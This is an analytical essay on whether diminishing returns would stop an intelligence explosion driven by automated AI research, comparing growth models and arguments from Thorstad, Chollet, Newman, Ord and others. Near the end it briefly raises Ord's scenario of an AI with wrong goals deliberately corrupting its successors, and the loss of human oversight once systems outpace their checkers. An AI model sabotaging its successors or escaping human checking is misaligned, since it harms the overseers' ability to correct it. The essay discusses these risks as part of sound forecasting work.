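# Whether early exponential progress makes diminishing returns irrelevant to a short intelligence explosion

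## The claim, the feedback loop and the growth model

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that years of progress at the earlier pace happen in months or a few years. The idea depends on a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research, the research yields better AI systems, and those systems do more and better research. This was a thought experiment for decades, but it has become a practical question because AI systems now do a good deal of the work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, where the AI systems' share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But code is only part of research, and full automation of AI research, the point at which AI systems can do all the research work of human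 AI researchers, has not yet been reached.

The oldest doubt about the loop is that it will run into diminishing returns, meaning that each improvement tends to need more research effort than the last. If the difficulty of improving AI grows faster than AI systems' ability to improve it, the loop slows down on its own and the explosion dies out.

Some people dismiss concerns about diminishing returns because they expect progress to be exponential at first and a short intelligence explosion to end before diminishing returns matter. This argument may well be partly right, but it combines three claims that need quite different evidence.

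### Three readings of the claim

The full argument, from an exponential start to the irrelevance of diminishing returns, is hard to find in print. The closest published statements each support part of it.

The strongest version of the claim is that diminishing returns never matter. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) comes closest to this with the observation that the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit even though its terms keep shrinking. Progress can therefore continue forever despite diminishing returns, but it can still be far too slow for an explosion. This sum needs 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 270 million to pass 20.

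A more modest claim is that diminishing returns do matter, but too late to prevent a large burst (a limited period of much faster progress, whether or not it keeps accelerating). *The Singularity May Be Near* also makes a version of this claim, saying that the limits of intelligence may be too far away to affect what anyone observes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) argues more carefully that if AI capability levels off only many orders of magnitude above its starting point, a model of explosive growth could cover an enormous range of capability even if it fits only briefly.

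Both of these passages, however, are about ceilings, meaning levels that progress cannot pass. Diminishing returns increase the effort each step takes, even far below any ceiling. Someone could be certain that the ceiling is a trillion times higher than today's level and still have no idea whether the first factor of ten will take a month or a decade. Distant limits therefore imply a large burst only with a further premise about how quickly the steps get harder.

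On the last reading, early exponential growth is evidence that diminishing returns are weak, because strong ones would already be bending the curve. But the first half of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, as the blog post *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) makes a better argument. It compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, and concludes that the feedback probably outweighs the diminishing returns. The shape of the output curve alone would not have supported this conclusion, which comes from a ratio of outputs to inputs.

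Someone can consistently accept one of these claims and reject the others. A person who thinks diminishing returns will eventually end the acceleration can still expect a huge burst of progress first. Claiming that they will never end it requires assuming that returns stay high enough at every level AI might reach, which is a strong assumption about research nobody has done yet.

### Good's feedback loop

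The idea of the feedback loop goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultra-intelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

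Good's argument leaves open how large each improvement is and how long it takes. A machine might design one that is 50% better or 0.5% better, and it might take a week or ten years. Good's premises are true in all of these cases, but only some of them resemble an explosion. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) objects to the word "unquestionably" for roughly this reason, arguing that greater intelligence might bring only small gains in the ability to design machines. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky did not want to dismiss Good's thesis, but he too identified the key issue as the returns, meaning how much more ability a system gains when it uses its earlier gains to improve itself.

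The philosopher Nick Bostrom modelled the loop with a simple equation, in which a system's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If recalcitrance stays constant while the system puts its own growing intelligence into the effort, intelligence grows exponentially. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) reconstructs Bostrom's argument this way and criticises him for omitting the case where recalcitrance rises with intelligence. In one simple version of that case, growth tends towards linear. The growth path therefore depends heavily on whether improvement gets harder and by how much.

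### Ideas getting harder to find

The best-known evidence that research in general gets harder comes from economists. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures research productivity in a series of fields by dividing each field's growth rate by its number of researchers. It counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so a scientist who is paid more counts for more.

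Their main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. This steady growth of around 35% a year (compounded continuously) lasted nearly half a century, but sustaining it took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues estimated that increase from the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. Depending on what is included, the increase ranges from 8-fold on their narrowest industry-wide count to 26-fold on their broadest. The central 18-fold estimate implies that research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

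Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity has fallen across the American economy as a whole, not just in chips. Since the 1930s, it has fallen by a factor of 41 while research effort has risen 23-fold.

The word "harder" is open to question. A commentary from Equitable Growth, a Washington research centre, points out that some 25 doublings made chips about 32 million times as dense as they were in the early 1970s. It may not be surprising that going from 32 million to 64 million takes more people than going from one to two. In absolute terms, each researcher now adds far more transistors than a researcher did in 1971. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, remarking that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Both sides accept the numbers but disagree about whether to measure progress in absolute or percentage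 terms. For an intelligence explosion, percentage terms are the useful ones, because what matters is how long each doubling takes.

### The growth model

Most of the recent quantitative work on intelligence explosions puts Good's loop and Bloom's finding into one equation. The equation comes from semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain why ever more researchers had not made economies grow ever faster:

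dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which A increases. In economics A stands for technology in general, but here it stands for software efficiency, meaning how much AI capability or AI labour a fixed amount of computing hardware yields. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive that labour is. The exponents λ and β describe two different ways in which returns diminish.

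The exponent λ, which is at most 1, reflects how much effort is lost when more people work on a problem in parallel. Some of them duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way, which economists call "stepping on toes". There is no such loss when λ is 1, but when λ is 0.5, going twice as fast takes four times as many researchers.

The exponent β > 0 represents how quickly researchers use up the easy ideas, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and other works call "fishing out". Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples from AI: deleting duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Both were fairly easy and useful, but researchers can make each discovery only once. The larger β is, the faster the easy ideas run out.

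To see what this does to growth, divide both sides by A. The left side becomes the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ L^λ A^(−β)

Suppose first that the researchers are human and their number stays fixed. Then only A changes on the right-hand side, and each time software efficiency doubles, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β. A research staff of constant size therefore cannot sustain even exponential growth. To hold the growth rate steady, L^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. This happened with chips because the industry kept hiring.

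Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of hardware C. The amount of research labour is then the hardware multiplied by what each unit of hardware yields:

L = C·A

If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same machines can run twice as many AI researchers. No human profession has ever recruited like this. Chan and colleagues reckon that, after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years, where an expansion of that size took the population of American researchers seven decades. Putting C·A in place of L in the growth rate gives:

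growth rate = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With the hardware fixed, the exponent λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as software improves. Better software supplies more researchers, which raises the growth rate through λ, but it also leaves fewer easy ideas, which lowers the rate through β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if β is larger.

People usually express the comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to software research. It has a plain meaning: r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The reason is that doubling research labour multiplies L^λ by 2^λ, and this is enough to sustain the same growth rate at a level of A that is λ/β doublings higher. (The definition uses cumulative input because knowledge builds up from all past research. When input grows at a steady rate, the running total and the current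 level double together, so the two ways of counting agree.)

The threshold is r = 1. At that value, each doubling of research input produces exactly one doubling of software efficiency. This doubles the AI workforce, which supplies exactly the input needed for the next doubling, so the loop just sustains itself. If doubling the input produces more than one doubling of efficiency, Tadepalli observes, the larger workforce supplies more input than the next round needs. If it produces less, the input falls a little further short each round.

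*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses φ where the equation above has 1 − β. When AI labour can easily replace computing power in research, the paper's condition for explosive growth is φ + λ > 1, which is equivalent to λ > β. When AI labour cannot replace the hardware that experiments need, the condition is far more demanding, and r above 1 is no longer enough.

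The equation L = C·A makes two simplifications. Ord points out that a model of efficiency is, strictly speaking, a model of a labour explosion, in which AI researchers become more numerous but never smarter. He therefore treats it as something of a lower bound, since a real AI company could also work on intelligence. Tadepalli worries about the assumption that only the total amount of labour counts. It implies that a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That seems wrong, and if it is, a growing crowd of mediocre AI researchers may achieve much less than the equation implies.

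### Speeding up, holding steady and slowing down

The three cases are easiest to understand as sequences of doubling times. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes one month, and λ is 1, meaning that researchers working in parallel don't reduce each other's productivity.

| Returns to software research (r) | β | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
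|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 1.5 | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8, 4 | 75 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 months |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.35, 0.25 | 3.3 months |

With r below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so the percentage growth rate falls. In the top row of the table, software efficiency still grows as the square of time, so it gains more in absolute terms each month than it did the month before. Ord notes that diminishing returns of this mathematical form cannot by themselves bring A to a halt. But as with the series with shrinking terms, growth that never stops does not ensure that the gains arrive within a year.

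Growth is exponential when r is exactly 1, because every doubling takes the same time, and faster than exponential when r is above 1, because each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the bottom row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about three and a half months. Mathematicians call the end of that period, when the modeled quantity would become infinite, a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects the real quantity to go to infinity; the usual view is that the model stops fitting before then.

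The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked through an early example of this kind in 1985, which Ord retells. Computing speeds were doubling every two years. If AI systems running on those computers did the research, each doubling of speed would double the pace of research. The first doubling would take two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the infinite series would be over in four years. In the growth model, this is the case where β is zero, meaning that ideas never get harder to find, so we can learn little from it about whether an explosion would survive if they did.

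The claim about short explosions is appealing because of the early part of the table. Three doublings, an eightfold gain, take 4.4 months with r at 0.67 and 2.2 months with r at 2. Someone watching for only three months might struggle to tell the two apart. Ten doublings take about six years with r at 0.67 and about three months with r at 2.

The course of a burst also depends heavily on two things that r does not determine. The first is how long the initial doubling takes. The table assumes a month, and if it took a year, every entry would be twelve times as long. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* accordingly treats the initial speed-up, the value of r and the distance to the ultimate limits of software as separate quantities to estimate. The second is how sharply growth slows when r is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^d times as long as the last,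 where the slowdown exponent d is β − λ. If r stays at 0.67 but λ is 0.5 and β is 0.75, d falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the thousandfold gain takes about 25 months instead of 75.

Below, r always means the ratio λ/β. Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent on A once AI does the research, which is 1 + λ − β. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, so either one can be used to tell whether growth speeds up, but their values usually differ. In the bottom row of the table, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5; in the top row, the ratio is 0.67 and his exponent is 0.5.

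### Exponential growth can be slow

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, even a low one, though in ordinary speech "exponential" means very fast. A quantity that grows by 2% a year grows exponentially and takes 35 years to double. A Princeton CITP post gives the example of a savings account that pays 1%, whose balance grows exponentially without ever producing a wealth explosion. According to the same post, computing power grew by about 60% a year for decades, a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement in total, but changed society only gradually.

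This makes the phrase "exponential at first" ambiguous. If it means "fast at first", it describes the initial speed-up and implies nothing about diminishing returns. If it means a constant growth rate, with AI doing all the research on fixed hardware, then r equals 1 in the growth model. At r = 1, diminishing returns apply from the first day, and the growth of the AI workforce exactly cancels them. At r = 0.67, growth is slower than exponential from the first day, even if the difference is too small to see for a while.

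Today's exponential trends also don't show how progress would go on a fixed stock of hardware, because the inputs to research have been growing. Forethought cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95% interval: 5 to 14 months). During those years, the number of people working on AI and the hardware they had for experiments both grew quickly. The growth model implies that progress would have slowed if the number of people had stayed constant.

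Chips show how to take the inputs into account. During steady growth, r equals the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of research effort. For Moore's law this is 35% over 6.8%, or about 5, which means that density doubled about five times for every doubling of research effort. Moore's law is the textbook example of ideas getting harder to find, yet its returns are far above the threshold of 1. Chip progress never exploded because the feedback loop was open. Denser chips did not turn into more chip researchers, except indirectly, by earning the money to hire some. Whether AI software has comparable returns is a separate empirical question, and the published estimates for it fall on both sides of 1.

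An explosion in the sense of years of progress within months does not require faster-than-exponential growth. Ord gives the example of AI research that runs ten times as fast as it would with human researchers. The growth curve keeps its shape but is compressed in time, so each year brings a decade of human-speed progress and, he thinks, many of the dangers people associate with an explosion.

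## The view that diminishing returns end the explosion early

Most sceptics accept that AI systems may come to do AI research and that their first improvements may arrive quickly, but they doubt that this pace will last. The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most thorough case for this doubt in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may get close to the human level. He objects mostly to the growth that is supposed to follow.

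Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that self-improving AI systems will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they control humanity's future. Some of its defenders set the target at a hundred to a thousand times the human level. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold gain would take almost 350 years at 2% annual growth, and twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. Defenders therefore tend to assume faster-than-exponential growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousandfold gain within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

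Thorstad thinks this is unlikely enough that its defenders need to provide strong evidence for it, and that they haven't done so. He doesn't claim that it is impossible.

### Fishing from the same pond

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish caught live in shallow water and bite at anything. The remaining fish are deeper and warier, so a catch that used to take minutes eventually takes days or weeks.

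Thorstad gives figures for drug research and agriculture. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending. By the 2000s they approved less than one. In agriculture, developed countries raised their research spending by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields per acre dropped by 15%, so each dollar produced roughly half as much growth. Thorstad's other main example is Moore's law, for which he uses work by Bloom and colleagues. The drug figures are the most dramatic, but they may not be the cleanest measure of diminishing returns, because approvals per dollar also fall when regulators demand bigger trials.

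Thorstad thinks AI researchers would also face diminishing returns, because fishing out is "a feature of problems, not agents". Even a better researcher solves the easy problems first and then has only the difficult ones left. Part of the decline in human research productivity comes from how much people have to learn before they can contribute. Thorstad grants that AI systems would avoid this cause, because they handle large bodies of knowledge far better than people do, but he thinks the main cause would remain.

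This part of his argument seems right, and the other side mostly accepts it. In the growth model, β represents fishing out and stays above zero no matter who does the research. Even the accelerating case with r = 2 has a β of 0.5.

Thorstad adds that a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. This is also true, but it is only part of the calculation.

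### Harder need not mean slower

Thorstad put the conclusion more strongly on his blog than in the paper. He wrote that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the doublings will steadily slow down, even if AI systems do all the research. A commenter under *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that condenses the paper, replies that this is wrong, because in plenty of coherent models the AI systems' research output grows faster than the difficulty, so progress accelerates even though every step is harder. The commenter adds that the paper avoids this mistake.

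Thorstad explains in a footnote that diminishing research productivity concerns how much improvement a *fixed* amount of research produces. It is not a claim about how much research AI systems will supply, and that amount grows with every round of the feedback loop.

Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, and that researchers working in parallel don't slow each other down. After ten doublings, the next one takes 58 times as much research as the first did. But the AI workforce is by then 1,024 times as large, so this doubling takes about an eighteenth as long as the first. Successive doublings get longer only if the research they need more than doubles each time, which means r is below 1.

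We therefore cannot determine from Thorstad's productivity figures alone whether AI research would speed up or slow down. Chip research, for example, became 18 times less productive while its r was about 5. The figures are good evidence that β is above zero, but not that it is larger than λ.

A small slowdown also takes many doublings to compound into a long delay. Suppose the research needed rises by a factor of 2.2 with each doubling, so that r is slightly below 1 and each doubling takes 10% longer than the last. If the first takes a month, fifty doublings take about 97 years, compared with four years and two months if there were no slowdown. Over fifty doublings, Thorstad is clearly right. But the first ten, a thousandfold gain, take only 16 months instead of 10. With a factor of 3 they would take more than nine years, so the speed of the early gains depends heavily on whether the decline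 is small.

The commenter relies on models from economics in which steady investment in technology can produce faster and faster growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord argues that growth towards infinity in a finite time (a singularity) is harder to achieve than recent models of this kind suggest. It requires the generation time, meaning the time one round of the loop takes from one AI system to its improved successor, to shrink rapidly towards zero. This is a reason to doubt the most extreme growth curves, but with or without a singularity, it doesn't follow that progress slows down because further improvements get harder.

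### More researchers or smarter ones

The same commenter thinks the best arguments for an explosion don't need a measure of intelligence. They depend instead on the price of a year's worth of research. If research by AI systems lowers that price quickly enough, AI will soon do orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people. The commenter admits this doesn't show that AI systems will be orders of magnitude *smarter* than people, but thinks the extra labour would have many of the same practical effects.

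Thorstad separately argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the quantities underlying it, such as computing power. He cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. He also notes that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. If so, exponential growth in intelligence requires the underlying quantities to grow faster than exponentially.

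This argument is weakened by the fact that whether growth is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither ratings nor odds are obviously the correct measure of intelligence, and Thorstad can reasonably ask those who predict a thousandfold increase what would increase a thousandfold.

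So this objection counts against inferring a thousandfold gain in intelligence from a thousandfold gain in software efficiency, but it is a much weaker objection to the prediction that AI companies will have vastly more research labour.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers stated the opposing assumption most explicitly. His 2010 proportionality thesis holds that a given percentage increase in intelligence always brings at least a similar percentage increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves, that system can build one 10% more intelligent again, and so on. This assumption rules out the decline that Thorstad expects.

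Chalmers recognized that diminishing returns might prevent an intelligence explosion. He describes a case in which a 10% increase leads to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each generation still improves on the last, but the gains shrink so quickly that the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a relatively small difference in their design abilities led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

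Thorstad objects that this evidence is local, while Chalmers needs global evidence. It comes from a single, very favourable point on the curve, since Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had taken the easy ideas. Sceptics can accept that the thesis held in the 1940s, but they deny that it will keep holding through a long series of self-improvements. Thorstad also objects that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was but could not have done his work.

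Both objections seem correct as criticisms of the Turing example. Chalmers has a partial defence, because he needs the thesis to hold only for a limited number of steps, perhaps a hundred, as long as they add up to superintelligence. But a hundred steps of 10% multiply to a nearly 14,000-fold increase, and an anecdote about one mathematician can't support a claim that large.

The local-versus-global objection also applies, in a weaker form, to Forethought's argument about AI software. That argument rests on years of data, which are much better evidence than Chalmers's Turing example. But all of the data come from before full automation, and an estimate of r from that period may not hold several doublings later. The same limit applies to every estimate of r based on past data, including any below 1.

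Thorstad's favourite example of why early growth may not last is world population. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, growing exponentially or faster for much of the century. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which it would become infinite by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. The United Nations projected in 2019 that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

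The population example is an excellent lesson about extrapolating curves but a weaker analogy for diminishing returns. Population growth slowed largely because people chose to have fewer children, not because the next billion was harder to produce. Thorstad also calls the eventual effect on population "relatively modest", but growth from 1.6 to 11 billion is roughly a sevenfold increase, and the same increase in AI research labour over a few months might seem large to people living through it.

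### Steps that get harder at the start

Thorstad argues that diminishing returns slow progress most in the later rounds. Steve Newman, in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, suspects that they could set in just as AI takes over the research.

Newman imagines a manufacturer who spends his profits on research. The research makes his factory more efficient, which raises profits and funds more research, until the company makes everything on Earth and starts settling other planets. No real company has managed this, and Newman explains why with a simple example. A firm that spends $10 million a year on making widgets pays $5 million for a process that is 3% more efficient. It saves $300,000 a year, so it needs more than 16 years to get its money back. The feedback is real, but each round of research returns too little to pay for the next. Similarly, teachers train the next generation of teachers,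 but education has not improved explosively.

These examples show that a feedback loop need not run away. They are weaker evidence about AI research, because in most of them only a little of each gain goes back into the next round. After full automation, better software directly supplies more researchers. Newman recognizes this and roughly estimates that full automation might multiply the AI workforce by 100. He still expects a limited effect, partly because the hardware for experiments would not also grow a hundredfold. His other reasons concern improvements becoming harder to find.

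Today's AI systems learned largely from text that people wrote, and Newman doubts that such text can make them much more capable than humans. By the time they reach human level, the easy improvements will have been made, as in any mature technical field. He also suggests that intelligence far above human level may be disproportionately difficult to achieve because there are too many facts and connections to keep track of. He compares this to rockets, which can only just escape Earth's gravity and could hardly reach orbit from a moderately larger planet.

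If Newman is right about the timing, there would be no early period in which diminishing returns could be ignored, and that would seriously weaken the claim about short explosions. He can imagine progress running at twice its usual speed for several years, or AI researchers merely keeping the existing pace going a little longer, as printing circuits with extreme ultraviolet light did for Moore's law.

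He is less sure about AI systems that are much better at AI research than a typical researcher at a leading AI company. He thinks a rapid acceleration and a stall are both conceivable at that level, so the "might" in his title expresses real uncertainty.

The essay dates from when GPT-4 was current, and its remark that AI could do little of the work of AI research is now out of date. Training data remains a concern. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a 2026 article in Transformer, reports that some people expect many such difficulties to make progress significantly slower than in forecasts of an explosion within a year. Newman himself mentions one way around the problem, which is that AI systems already generate training data for other AI systems.

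Newman's argument about data is the most interesting of his reasons because it explains why progress might get harder near the human level in particular. His general point about easy improvements gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in difficulty there. He presents the complexity limit only as a possibility. So he plausibly explains why the burst could be short, but doesn't yet have evidence that r will be low when automation arrives.

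### Chollet's model and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, goes further than either of them. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) argues that science progresses linearly even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially, because better tools and more people only offset the growing difficulty of research. In his view, the progress of a self-improving AI without growing resources would eventually dwindle to nothing.

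Chollet supports this with a small simulation of 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 points of effort each, and each chooses the remaining discoveries that bring the most impact for that effort. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher contributes 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. He concludes that impact falls exponentially.

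He then builds this into a model of a self-improving AI. Each discovery makes the AI faster but adds less knowledge than the one before, by a constant factor. The AI's total knowledge therefore approaches a ceiling, and its speed levels off. It ends up making ever smaller discoveries at a constant rate.

The model's conclusion depends entirely on impact falling by the same factor each time, but his own simulation doesn't support that assumption. With a constant factor, the third researcher would have contributed about 120 points, less than half of the reported 246. The figures fit much better if total impact grows as the square root of total effort, which would give the second and third researchers about 332 and 255 points.

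In the growth model, a square root corresponds to r = 0.5. An AI whose research speed rose in proportion to its knowledge would then progress linearly until the pool of discoveries ran low. This would not be an explosion, but it would be far from stagnation. The value of 0.5 also comes from an invented pool of discoveries, and Chollet says he chose its random distributions because he had no data.

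He concedes that progress could be "locally exponential" at the start of the curve if there are enough big discoveries to make.

Chollet returned to the subject in a 2017 essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He pointed out that self-improving systems are already common, from robots that build robots to empires that use their armies to expand. But he argued that bottlenecks, diminishing returns and outside reactions prevent them from achieving exponential progress in practice. Yudkowsky answered him almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

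Yudkowsky's simplest reply is that world GDP has grown exponentially despite every bottleneck along the way. This refutes the claim that such systems *cannot* grow exponentially, but it doesn't show that an explosion would follow. The world economy grows by a few per cent a year, and its workforce and research effort have grown along with it.

Yudkowsky also accuses Chollet of reasoning that self-improvement is "bounded, therefore harmless". He observes that a supernova isn't infinitely hot, but a flame-resistant suit won't help you survive one. This is a good reply to any argument from ultimate limits, but diminishing returns can set in long before those limits are reached.

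Chollet had also asserted that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks him to imagine AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but not to new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that progress might then speed up by a factor of only 50, because the researchers would have to wait for their computers. Even with 95% of the extra speed wasted, progress would still be very fast. A sceptic should object that the example doesn't show how long that speed would last as the easy ideas ran out.

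Yudkowsky largely agrees with Chollet that scientific progress has looked roughly linear in recent history. He blames human bureaucracies that undermine their own work, and wouldn't expect a single unified agent to do the same. He offers little evidence for this in his reply, and if he is wrong about the cause, Chollet's observation remains a problem for anyone expecting an explosion.

Whether progress is linear depends on how it is measured, and Chollet judged physics by general impression. For AI software, Epoch has at least estimated training efficiency, and its improvement has been far from linear. Growing research effort helped to produce that trend, but Chollet's general law about science still seems to describe AI software poorly.

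MIRI's reply also includes an example that bears on Newman's worry about human data. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself, and within three days it was far stronger than any person, so human data did not limit its ability. However, Go has exact rules that determine who won, while most open research questions have no such clear way to tell whether an answer is right.

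### How far is far enough

Thorstad concedes that diminishing research productivity may not seriously threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", but he argues that it does threaten research that is supposed to improve AI by many orders of magnitude.

Someone who expects a short explosion can accept that diminishing returns end rapid growth, because they need only a brief burst of it. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson pursue this argument in their reply to Thorstad. So the disagreement is largely about how much progress would count as an explosion, and how much can happen while fishing out (the growing difficulty of finding new ideas) is still mild.

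One commenter under *Summary* asked why an intelligence explosion would need to last more than a few days. Thorstad, apparently, replied that accelerating growth that soon stops would resemble the growth of world population between 1800 and 2000, which is impressive but hardly a break in history comparable to crossing the event horizon of a black hole. The commenter responded that the break comes when people are no longer the smartest agents and no longer control their own fate, however growth continues afterwards.

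They have different endpoints in mind. If the explosion has to produce machines a thousand times more intelligent than people, progress has a long way to go, and the obstacles Thorstad describes could stop it along the way. If it only has to take AI systems clearly past human ability, it may not have far to go, because full automation of AI research already starts from systems that can do everything human AI researchers do. Thorstad's arguments give little reason to think that progress must stop before that point. Newman's arguments might give one, if he is right that the steps get harder in exactly that range.

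Diminishing returns depend on how much progress has been made, not how much time has passed, which complicates the argument for both sides. An explosion that lasts only a year can still use up decades' worth of easy ideas. In chip research, productivity halved about every ten years. If AI software behaved the same way, an explosion that brought three years of software progress would reduce research productivity by less than a fifth, while one that packed thirty years of progress into a single year would cut it to about an eighth.

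## The view that a short burst of progress is enough

Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not stop research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Some people think that even this much progress would make an intelligence explosion dangerous. They think the danger comes from how much changes before people can respond, so it matters fairly little whether progress later keeps accelerating or fizzles, meaning that it slows on its own because each doubling takes longer than the last.

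### A weaker hypothesis

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson make this case in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), their reply to Thorstad and other sceptical philosophers. They define the singularity hypothesis as the claim that a period of rapid technological progress will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research. Unlike the hypothesis Thorstad criticises, theirs doesn't specify how intelligent AI must become or require progress to keep accelerating.

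Kirk-Giannini and Davidson divide the hypothesis into a weak and a strong version. They think the strong growth that sceptics doubt is plausible, and they support it with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model. But they don't want the case for concern to depend on it. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, and that the arguments for it are considerably stronger and the objections to it much weaker. In the growth model, the weak version roughly corresponds to a short burst of progress, while the strong version needs returns high enough to sustain rapid growth for a long time.

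The philosophy talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* makes a similar distinction. It treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but treats it as credible that self-improvement could change AI systems' capabilities within a short time in ways that matter for safety.

A short burst of progress might be nearly as worrying as a long explosion, because many of the dangers depend on thresholds. For example, people lose the ability to check an AI system's work once the system is clearly better at it than they are, even if it isn't vastly better. That system would still exist if progress stalled a week later. A stall would help, though, by giving people time to study the systems they had built. The later shape of the curve therefore still matters for harms that take longer than the burst, or that people could undo afterwards.

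### Ten times the speed on the same curve

The simplest version of this view is Ord's example of a tenfold speed-up, in which automation turns the human-only course of AI progress, A(t), into A(10t). Each year then brings a decade of human-only progress, but the curve keeps its shape.

Ord worries that self-improvement would speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. AI capabilities would get ahead of safety research, of deliberation inside AI companies and of society's ability to understand and respond. With bigger jumps between releases, society would also lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. At ten times the speed, a company that releases a model every six months would put five years of AI progress into each release.

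He also expects a wider gap between the leading AI system and its rivals, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. If a rival is three months behind, a tenfold speed-up makes that lag equal to 30 months of progress at the earlier pace. None of this requires the curve to bend upwards. Ord also lists a danger that doesn't depend on speed. A single AI system with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors if it did the research that produced them.

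In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold speed-up by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a much riskier course. Because people would not speed up along with technology, MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest imagining that technology changes at its actual historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

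This is a strong case that a lasting tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, whatever the shape of the curve. But whether the speed-up lasts depends on diminishing returns.

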